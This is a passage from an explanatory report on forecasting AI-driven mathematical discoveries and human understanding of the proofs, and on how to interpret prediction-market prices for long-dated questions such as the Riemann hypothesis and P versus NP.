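- when it would become public

The models were best at choosing the method, which GPT-5.4 got right 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. No model scored above 53% on predicting whether an advance would happen, while always answering "no" would have scored 57%. For example, GPT-5.4 was asked whether researchers would show by December 2025 that a type of compound strengthens opioid pain relief in mice without worsening side effects on breathing and the heart. It answered "no" and predicted November 2029, but the finding appeared in December 2025.

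Many of the yes/no questions were real findings with a detail changed to make them false, so the models had to predict exactly how an experiment would turn out. That is harder than judging whether a field will make progress. Near-chance results on such questions don't show that AI can't forecast broader events, such as whether a readable proof of the Riemann hypothesis will appear by 2028.

All six models also predicted dates that were too late, with median errors from 4 to 26 months. Part of this could come from how Wu and colleagues chose the advances, since all of them had happened by March 2026. If 100 advances were each equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years, the best median forecast for each would be five years. After two years, about 20 would have arrived, and in a test that used only those 20, every forecast would be too late even though the forecaster had made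 the best possible predictions.

Selection probably doesn't explain everything. Wu and colleagues also set some questions before anyone knew the answers. For one of these, all the models predicted a date later than May 2026, when AI reached 83% on a test of using a computer. They also gave people and GPT-4o, an older model, the same information about 100 advances in AI. People were right 73% of the time about whether an advance would happen, compared with 52.5% for the model, and they were better at predicting dates. But they answered after many of the advances had happened, and may have remembered some despite instructions to skip any they recognised.

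Giving the models more background helped only a little with dates. When GPT-5.4 could search only for information from before its cutoff, it closed less than a sixth as much of the gap as when it searched without restrictions, which could have turned up the answer. These results may understate what AI can now do, because the model that proved the Riemann hypothesis is newer than any of the six models tested.

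Another approach is to forecast which ideas scientists will combine. Researchers draw a network in which each point is a concept and a line joins two concepts that appear in the same paper. They then predict which new lines will appear, partly from how many neighbours two concepts share, giving more weight to neighbours with few other connections. *Explainable Forecasting of Scientific Breakthroughs from Concept Network Dynamics* (2026) notes that earlier methods already scored above 0.90 on a standard measure. A score of 0.90 means that, given one pair of concepts that scientists go on to connect and one pair that they don't, the method ranks the first pair higher 90% of the time.

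That is less useful than it sounds, because most pairs never connect. If perhaps 100 out of 100,000 pairs will connect, a method that flags 80 of those and 15% of the rest produces about 15,000 false alarms, so fewer than one in 180 of its predictions comes true. The forecasts also cover only the early signs of a breakthrough. They might be more useful for tracking understanding after a discovery. For example, if papers began to connect long chains of theta lifts with problems other than the Riemann hypothesis, that would suggest mathematicians were using the idea, provided that people rather than AI systems had made the connection.

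### Do errors about discovery carry over to understanding?

AI proved famous theorems earlier than forecasters expected. This justifies moving forecasts of when people will understand the proofs somewhat earlier, because an earlier discovery leaves more time before any fixed deadline. It does not show that forecasters also overestimate how long people take to understand a proof.

The Riemann proof shows how much a forecast of human understanding can change when a proof appears, even if the forecaster learns nothing about how long understanding takes. In early November 2026, a hypothetical forecaster might have assumed a constant rate of arrival for the proof, with a median wait of nine years, and thought that understanding would follow 2, 6 or 15 years later with equal probability. Under those assumptions, the chance that people would understand the proof within nine years was about 21%.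 Once the proof appeared, the chance rose to 67%, because delays of 2 and 6 years would both fit within nine years.

It is less clear whether the delays themselves should change. Forecasters may have underestimated AI's ability to explain as well as its ability to prove, since both depend on handling difficult mathematics. Sernau and Claude needed only five days to produce a much shorter version of the Riemann proof, along with a readable edition. But forecasters who underestimated how many theorems AI would prove probably also underestimated how many would compete for the same specialists' attention, which would lengthen the delay for most results.

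The errors about carbon capture and hydrogen are a reason not to assume that everything involving new technology will happen sooner than people think. Mayland makes a similar point about self-driving taxis, which provided 0.27% of rides booked through apps in the United States in late 2024. He expected their share to double every year, reaching 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030, whereas the median expert expected 7.3% in 2027. Mayland thinks that AI's abilities grow quickly but that regulations and manufacturing limits slow their use. Those limits don't stop mathematicians from reading a proof, but mathematicians do need years of training, which AI's faster discoveries haven't yet shortened.

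Understanding may be easier to forecast than discovery because more of the evidence is public. Anyone can now count the guides to the proof, the seminars about it and the students who choose to work on it, but in October 2026 nobody outside Anthropic could see how close Alpöge and Claude were to finding it. However, forecasters have no record of scored forecasts on such questions, and can only draw on the delays in famous cases from before AI could prove theorems.

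Forecasters could start building a record with short-range questions, such as whether a complete written proof will appear by the end of 2027. They would have scores within about a year, for forecasts about understanding rather than discovery. Those scores might not help identify whom to trust about 2040, though. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-range questions and their beliefs about risks to humanity by 2100, so short-range accuracy gave little guidance on which of those beliefs were right. Averaging many forecasts may be safer than looking for the best forecaster. In Tetlock's study, averaging helped most with the 25-year questions.

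## How to read a market probability on such a question

A market also averages many people's forecasts, but gives more weight to people who stake more money. On a question about 2036 or 2040, the price also depends on what else traders could do with that money, who will settle the question, and whether the site will still exist to pay them. So when a share costs 40 cents, traders may believe the probability is well above or below 40%.

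### When the price equals the average belief

How closely a price follows traders' beliefs depends on how much they are willing to stake. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, began with traders who have logarithmic utility. To such traders, going from $1,000 to $2,000 is worth as much as going from $2,000 to $4,000, and they never risk everything they have. At a price of *p*, someone with wealth *y* who believes the probability is *q* buys this many "yes" shares:

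*y* × (*q* − *p*) / (*p* × (1 − *p*))

If the answer is negative, they buy that many "no" shares instead. Every "yes" share needs a matching "no" share, and the two sides match only when the price equals the average belief, weighted by wealth.

Suppose one trader has $1,000 and thinks there is a 60% chance that specialists will understand a proof by 2030, while another has $3,000 and thinks the chance is 20%. The average of their beliefs, weighted by money, is (1,000 × 0.6 + 3,000 × 0.2) / 4,000, or 30%, compared with an unweighted average of 40%. At a price of 30 cents, the first trader buys about 1,429 "yes" shares for $429, and the second buys 1,429 "no" shares for $1,000. Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggest that the weighted average may be the better forecast if traders with a good record have grown richer.

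This result assumes that traders take the price as given and that the event affects their wealth only through the bet. The second assumption is doubtful for questions about AI. A mathematician who expects to lose work if AI settles P versus NP might buy "yes" shares as insurance, even at a price that seems too high.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz also tried other assumptions about traders' attitudes to risk. When traders' beliefs covered a range of 10 percentage points, the price was usually within a point of their average belief. The gap grew as traders disagreed more, and it was widest for prices near zero or a dollar. On the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, a share in George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, and polls found that about 62% of people thought he was more likely to win. Wolfers and Zitzewitz worked out which beliefs could have produced both figures, and the average belief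 was close to 55% under every set of assumptions they tried.

*Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2005) assumes that traders care only about their expected profit. Such traders stake their whole budget whenever the price differs from their belief, so the price depends on how much money is on each side, not on how strongly traders disagree with it. A price of 50 cents, with half the money on "yes", can therefore reflect an average belief anywhere from just over 25% to just under 75%. The average is at the low end if the "yes" traders all believe 51% and the others believe 0%, and at the high end if the "yes" traders are certain and the others believe 49%.

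The same reasoning works at any price. At 25 cents, a dollar buys four "yes" shares but only one and a third "no" shares, so the numbers of shares match when a quarter of the money is on "yes". At a price of *p* dollars, a fraction *p* of the money belongs to people who think the probability is above *p*, and the rest to people who think it is below. The lowest possible average belief is *p* × *p*, or *p*², and the highest is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × *p*, or 2*p* − *p*². The average can therefore be anywhere from 0.25% to 9.75% at a price of 5 cents, and from 16% to 64% at 40 cents. Manski also assumes that budgets are fixed and unrelated to beliefs, and that traders take the price as given.

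Few people bet everything they have over a one-point disagreement, as Manski's traders do, so Wolfers and Zitzewitz's traders are more realistic. But their reassuring results depend on people roughly agreeing, and people disagree sharply about whether humans will understand AI's science. Suppose people who put the chance of readable explanations at 90% hold 40% of the money, and people who put it at 20% hold the rest. Traders with logarithmic utility would set a price of 48 cents and Manski's traders would set one of 40 cents, neither of which matches what any trader believes.

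The economics blog Marginal Revolution called Manski's paper something of a red herring. Its post *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) argues that a price is useful because it predicts the event, whether or not it matches the average belief, and that Manski offered no better way to combine what people know. That is a good answer for elections, because researchers can count how often 40-cent shares have paid out. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) describes the findings of such studies as broadly positive but mixed. Nobody can do the same count for questions about what people will understand in 2040, so a reader has to consider who is trading and why.

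### What waiting does to a ten-year price

A trader who buys a share can't use that money for anything else until the question resolves or someone buys the share. Suppose a savings account pays 4% a year and the market pays no interest. Over ten years, a dollar in the account grows to $1.48. A trader who is certain that the answer is "no" can buy a "no" share and collect $1 at the end. This beats the savings account only if the share costs less than $1/1.48, or about 68 cents. The prices of "yes" and "no" add up to $1, so "yes" has to cost more than about 32 cents. If it costs 30 cents, even a trader who knows the answer would earn more by leaving the money in the savings account.

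The table shows the prices at which people who are certain of the outcome would start to bet if they had to hold their shares until the deadline.

| Years to deadline | Certain of "no": bets if "yes" costs more than | Certain of "yes": bets if "yes" costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 cents | 96.2 cents |
| 5 | 17.8 cents | 82.2 cents |
| 10 | 32.4 cents | 67.6 cents |
| 20 | 54.4 cents | 45.6 cents |

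Over 20 years the savings account more than doubles the money. At 50 cents, neither side would trade, even if everyone knew the answer.

People who are less certain have even less reason to bet. On the ten-year question, a trader who puts the chance at 10% would buy "no" only if "yes" cost more than 39 cents, and would buy "yes" only if it cost less than 7 cents. A few enthusiasts could therefore hold the price at 30 cents even if everyone else who looked at the question thought the chance was 10%, because none of those people would bet.

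Traders don't always have to wait for a question to resolve. Someone who buys "no" at 70 cents and sells it a year later at 80 has made 14%, though this depends on other traders changing their minds. "Yes" can also pay out years before the deadline if the event happens early, whereas "no" usually pays out only after the deadline. This makes "yes" more attractive on many long questions and tends to push its price up.

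Like lost interest, fees and the risk that a site will fail discourage people from betting against an unlikely outcome. Readers of Astral Codex Ten discussed an extreme case in early 2021. Donald Trump had left office, but a Polymarket share that would pay if he was president on 31 March still cost about 6 cents. One reader reckoned that betting against it would return about 4% after fees. Others had better uses for their money, or didn't want to leave it for two months on a new site that might disappear with it, so the price didn't mean that informed people saw a 6% chance.

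### The record of long-dated markets

Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, predicted that a long wait for a market to resolve would push prices towards 50 cents. When "yes" costs 80 cents, its buyers tie up four times as much money per share as the people betting against them, so more of the buyers drop out and the price falls. When "yes" costs 20 cents, the reverse happens and the price rises.

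Page and Clemen tested this on more than 500,000 transactions in 1,787 markets on the exchange Intrade, each lasting about a month or longer. Events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3% of the time, and events priced at 80 cents happened 87.4% of the time. In political markets the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%. As the model predicted, prices more than 100 days before a market ended were less accurate than later ones. Contrary to the model, prices very close to zero or a dollar seemed accurate. Page and Clemen suggest that some people trading at those prices may enjoy gambling or want to influence what others think.

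The longest of these markets lasted 649 days, so the study is evidence for the direction of the bias on a ten-year question but not for its size. A reader who corrected a 20-cent price in a 2036 market to 15% would be extrapolating from much shorter markets.

Market prices can still be better than the alternatives for forecasting distant events. *Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run* (Berg, Nelson and Rietz, 2008) compared an election market with polls for the US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 and found that the market was more accurate, including more than 100 days before the election. But polls are a weak benchmark that far ahead, since they measure how people would vote now. These markets also forecast vote shares and ran for months rather than decades.

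The bias has causes besides the wait for payment. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2025) found in *Makers and Takers* that Kalshi's prices are fairly accurate and improve as a market nears its close, but that cheap shares still win too rarely for buyers to break even. In another version of the study, Bürgi and colleagues show that modest disagreement among traders and a slight tendency to overstate small probabilities are enough to produce this pattern. If they are right, unlikely events would be somewhat overpriced even if traders were paid at once.

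### When the ruling differs from the event

A share pays according to the resolver's ruling, which may not match what happened. Suppose traders see a 60% chance that specialists will understand the Riemann proof by 2032. If specialists do understand it, there is a 70% chance that the judges will rule "yes" and a 30% chance that they will find too few people took the test. If specialists don't understand it, there is still a 10% chance of a "yes" ruling, perhaps because the judges mistake fluent answers for understanding. The total chance of a "yes" ruling is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 46%, so the fair price is 46 cents. A reader who took that price as the chance of understanding would underestimate it by 14 points.

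The probability that specialists understand the proof is the price minus the rate of false "yes" rulings, divided by the difference between the true and false "yes" rates: (0.46 − 0.1) / (0.7 − 0.1) = 0.6. If the judges are more lenient, with rates of 90% and 30%, the same price implies a probability of only 27%. With the stricter judges, the price should stay between 10 and 70 cents, however much traders know about the proof.

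A market on a scientific prize may not resolve "yes" even after a problem has been solved. The crypto wallet Solflare lists a market called *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?*, which requires an official announcement from the Clay Mathematics Institute for a "yes". In June 2026 the price was 13% for an award before 2028 and 58% for one before 2035. OpenAI and Anthropic then settled two of the problems within three months of each other. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that nobody had won a prize by early December. OpenAI doesn't intend to seek one for its Navier–Stokes result.

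The 13% was far too high even as the probability of the ruling, because the institute's two-year waiting period already made an award before 2028 impossible. The interest traders gave up by tying up their money can't explain the price, since anyone able to buy "no" at 87 cents would have made about 15% in 18 months. Either traders hadn't read the institute's rules or too few people were trading to correct the error.

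Under Solflare's rules, a market could also resolve "no" after the institute had paid out. The rules require a "positive proof" and exclude counterexamples unless the market specifically allows them. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes OpenAI's result as showing that the Navier–Stokes equations can sometimes "blow up", meaning that a smooth flow can break down. The institute's official problem statement accepts a proof in either direction, but a resolver might call OpenAI's proof a counterexample.

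Some resolvers admit they will have to use judgement. The creator of Manifold's *Will AI resolve P vs NP by 2050?* calls one of its distinctions "a little fuzzy and subjective" and promises to follow the spirit of the question. Traders then have to forecast the creator's decision as well as the mathematics. Real money doesn't remove the problem. According to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026), traders on Polymarket twice proposed settling a question about old Bitcoin wallets as "yes", and others challenged the proposal both times. That question was about recorded transactions, which are much easier to check than understanding.

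Annulment also changes what a price means. Suppose a question asks whether specialists will understand an AI proof of P versus NP by 2035, and its creator will annul it if AI finds no proof. A trader sees a 50% chance of annulment, a 20% chance of "yes" and a 30% chance of "no". Annulled bets are refunded, so the fair price depends only on the last two outcomes and is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3), or 40 cents. That is twice the trader's 20% estimate that specialists will understand such a proof by 2035.

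### Few traders, old forecasts and sites that may close

A market price can reflect very little trading. If the highest offer to buy "yes" is 32 cents and the lowest offer to sell it is 48, a site may display the midpoint, 40 cents, although nobody has traded at that price. One person can then move the displayed price by ten points with a modest stake.

Play-money markets provide some evidence on how much trading it takes to make a price accurate. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* reports that the first 1,000 units of trading bring most of the accuracy. It also finds that, a few days after opening, the price of a market due to resolve in a year adds almost no information beyond how often such questions resolve "yes". Long-running markets become more accurate as their resolution date approaches, so a low-volume price on a new question about 2040 deserves very little weight.

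Traders who bet play money on a slow question can't use it on quicker ones in the meantime, although they give up no bank interest. Metaculus users don't have this problem because they stake nothing when they forecast. They still have to wait for their points, and one Astral Codex Ten reader gave up on the site because points a decade away didn't seem worth the effort.

Crowd forecasts can go stale for a related reason. A trader who stops paying attention to a market leaves an opportunity for others to profit, whereas a Metaculus user's old forecast still counts toward the crowd forecast until it loses weight with age. A forecaster who ranked in the site's top 50 said it was easy to beat the crowd by finding old questions that few people had updated. Often someone commented on such a question, others noticed it, and the forecast moved. A sudden change may therefore mean only that people have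 looked at the question again.

A site also has to survive long enough to score its forecasts. Readers of Astral Codex Ten quoted a note on a Metaculus question about whether Metaculus would exist in 2030. According to the note, forecasting 99% was the best way to earn points whatever the true chance, because "a non-existent Metaculus cannot make you lose points". The note included a request to answer in good faith anyway.

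The same incentive can affect any long-term question whose answer is linked to the site's survival. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will do nearly all scientific research by 2040, and that the forecasting site has a 45% chance of surviving if this happens and a 90% chance if it doesn't. The forecaster will then receive a score in 76.5% of cases (0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.9). The site survives and the answer is "yes" in 13.5% of cases (0.3 × 0.45), so the forecast that earns the most points on average is 13.5 / 76.5, or about 18%.

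Exchanges sometimes close. Computational Complexity's *Prediction Markets Redux* (2026) reports that Intrade, the source of Page and Clemen's data, went out of business after its chief executive died climbing Mount Everest.

Even if the exchange survives, a share's price can differ from a trader's probability because the money may be worth more or less to the winner. One Astral Codex Ten reader doubted that today's economy and currencies would survive a sudden leap in AI. Suppose a trader puts the chance of such a leap at 50% but expects a dollar to be worth half as much to them if it happens, because everything has become cheap. They would pay at most 33 cents for a "yes" share. If they expect to lose their job and need each dollar twice as much, they would pay up to 67 cents. The distortion should be smaller for a question about whether number theorists understand one proof, since that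 could happen without changing the economy much.

### Kalshi's prices on P versus NP

Kalshi's price for a resolution of P versus NP before 2028 jumped from 5% to over 50%, the clearest recent case of AI news moving a real-money price. On 25 November 2026, Mowshowitz also reported a price of 16% for a resolution in the 37 days left before 2027. A search in December found no later prices. EconoTimes' *K33* (2026) still described the problem as unresolved on 27 November.

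A move from 5% to 50% raises the odds from 1:19 to 1:1. For news of the Riemann proof to justify that move, the news would have to be 19 times as likely if somebody is about to settle P versus NP as if nobody is. If the earlier price should have been 15%, a factor of less than six would be enough. Mowshowitz hadn't known the market existed until the price jumped, which suggests few people had been watching it. Part of the rise may have corrected a neglected price.

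The prices for different years are also hard to reconcile. If the daily chance stayed at the level implied by 16% in 37 days, the chance of a resolution before 2028 would be 85%. A price near 50% is consistent with the 16% only if traders thought a resolution was more than three times as likely on a given day in late 2026 as on one in 2027, perhaps because they suspected that a company already had a proof and was about to announce it. Otherwise the 16% was too high, as Mowshowitz thought.

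Mowshowitz considered the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 senseless and too low. If the price for a resolution before 2028 is exactly 50%, the chance of one during 2027, given none in 2026, is 34 / 84, or 40%. At the same yearly chance, the price should be about 70% for a resolution before 2029 and 82% for one before 2030. Lower prices could still be reasonable if traders believe that P versus NP is either within reach of current methods, in which case someone will settle it soon, or far beyond them. A year without a proof would then make it more likely that the problem is far beyond current methods.

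None of these prices is about understanding, since "yes" could pay before anybody could explain the proof.

### Manifold's prices on 129 conjectures

Manifold's question on whether AI will solve one of 129 mathematical conjectures has a separate price for each year. In April 2026, 24 people had traded on it, and prices ranged from 29% for a solution before 2027 to 82% for one before 2040. The right-hand column below shows the implied chance of a solution in the year between each pair of neighbouring prices, if AI has solved none of the conjectures before that year.

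| Solution before | Price | Implied chance in the preceding year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 29% | – |
| 2028 | 42% | 18% |
| 2029 | 50% | 14% |
| 2030 | 53% | 6% |
| 2031 | 60% | 15% |
| 2032 | 68% | 20% |
| 2033 | 66% | Below zero |
| 2034 | 71% | 15% |

A solution that arrives before 2032 also arrives before 2033, so the price for 2033 should be at least as high as the price for 2032. A trader could buy "no" for 2032 at 32 and "yes" for 2033 at 66, paying 98 for a pair that returns at least 100 whatever happens. But correcting the error wasn't worth the trouble, because the guaranteed profit is only 2%, the trader might wait more than five years for it, and buying the shares would itself move the prices.

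The prices for the other years are only loosely consistent with each other. There is no obvious reason why AI should have a 6% chance in 2029 and a 20% chance in 2031. The prices support the broad conclusion that traders in April thought a solution was more likely than not by about 2030, but they don't support comparisons between particular years.

AI has since helped settle four of the 129 conjectures: the Jacobian conjecture, the Unique Games Conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis and the invariant subspace problem. One qualifying proof is enough for every year to resolve as "yes". The creator requires AI to have done more than 90% of the work, which might exclude the Riemann proof. The creator may also treat a proof as a collaboration if it depends on human work less than three months old. It would be surprising if all four failed these tests, so the 29% for 2026 looks too low, though events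 given 29% in a calibrated market still happen almost three times in ten.

The rules also require that most mathematicians accept the proof, but not that they understand it, so the 82% probability for 2040 doesn't measure how likely people are to understand it.

### How well the proposed remedies work

Paying interest on stakes directly reduces the cost of waiting. Maresca (2026) reports in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* that Kalshi has paid interest on open positions since October 2024 and Polymarket since September 2025, at rates similar to those of a good savings account. A platform could also lend traders money against their shares, but a search in December 2026 found no current source on which platforms do.

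Interest at the savings rate removes the 32-cent threshold. If "yes" stays at 30 cents for ten years, a trader who holds "no" earns 4% a year on 70 cents, the same rate as a savings account, and makes another 30 cents when the question resolves. A trader who expects 8% a year from stocks still has a reason not to buy "no", but interest lowers that trader's threshold from about 54 cents to about 37 cents. The exchanges calculate interest on a position's current value, so a trader who pays $500 for shares earns interest on only $250 if their price halves.

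Too few long markets have resolved since these policies began for anyone to measure their effect, so Maresca simulated markets with large language models as traders. Some markets lasted four days and others two years, with and without interest. The longer wait distorted prices by 0.72 percentage points, compared with about 6 points in an earlier theory and 4.7 to 10.9 in Page and Clemen's data. Interest removed about 83% of the loss of accuracy and raised the share of their wealth that traders put into the long markets from 17% to 62%.

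The simulated traders had the same information at both time horizons, and earlier studies suggest that such models trade more rationally than people do. Real markets probably have larger errors from other causes, which paying interest wouldn't remove. The experiment is good evidence that paying interest attracts traders over two years. On a question about understanding, though, those traders would still be unsure how the question will be resolved.

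Linked questions that settle sooner are another way to avoid a long wait. Suppose a market that will settle within about a year gives a 55% chance that a complete written version of the Riemann proof will appear by the end of 2027. A forecaster thinks specialists are 80% likely to understand the proof by 2035 if that happens and 40% likely if it doesn't. The overall forecast is 0.55 × 0.8 + 0.45 × 0.4, or 62%.

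The research organisation Rethink Priorities notes that this partly replaces one problem with another, because somebody has to forecast which milestones predict the final outcome and how well. In the example, the 55% comes from the market, but the 80% and 40% are still one person's untested opinion. If the right figures are 62% and 58%, news of a written proof should hardly change the long-range forecast. Linked questions are most useful when the milestone is a necessary step, such as someone writing out the hard bound in a form people can read.

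A third approach, reciprocal scoring, lets organisers pay forecasters within weeks instead of waiting for the event. Two groups study the same question, and each person is scored on how closely they predict the other group's median forecast. If people expect the other group to work hard and reason well, the best way to predict its answer is to work out the right answer themselves.

Reciprocal scoring fails when forecasters expect each other to make the same mistake. Suppose that in 2022 a superforecaster privately gave AI a 40% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025, but knew that the others were close to 2%. That person would have earned the most by answering about 2% too. An ordinary market would have rewarded them for disagreeing, though only after three years. Reciprocal scoring therefore suits questions where the evidence is public and people mainly need a reason to study it, but it is a poor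 way to discover that the experts are wrong about AI.

For a question about understanding in 2035, the best combination is probably a market that pays interest, separate short-term markets on a few necessary milestones, and judges named in advance. Reciprocal scoring could supply the estimates that link the milestones to the final outcome, as long as readers treat those estimates as expert opinion.

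### What to check when the price is 40%

1. **What has to happen for "yes" to pay?** The event may be a discovery, an accepted proof or a prize, none of which requires people to understand the result.
2. **How might the ruling go wrong?** With the strict judges described above, who recognise 70% of successes and wrongly accept 10% of failures, a price of 40% implies a 50% chance of the event.
3. **Can the resolver annul the question?** If so, the 40% applies only to the cases in which it gets an answer.
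4. **When does it pay, and do stakes earn interest?** On a ten-year question without interest, anyone who believes between 11% and 59% does better with a 4% savings account than with either side of the bet.
5. **Who is trading?** A handful of traders, a wide gap between buying and selling prices, or a forecast that nobody has updated for months are all reasons to give the number little weight.
6. **Do the neighbouring years fit?** A later deadline should never have a lower price, and the chance implied for each year should not jump about without a reason.
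7. **What would winning be worth?** If "yes" would also transform the economy or close the site, the price may differ from what traders believe.
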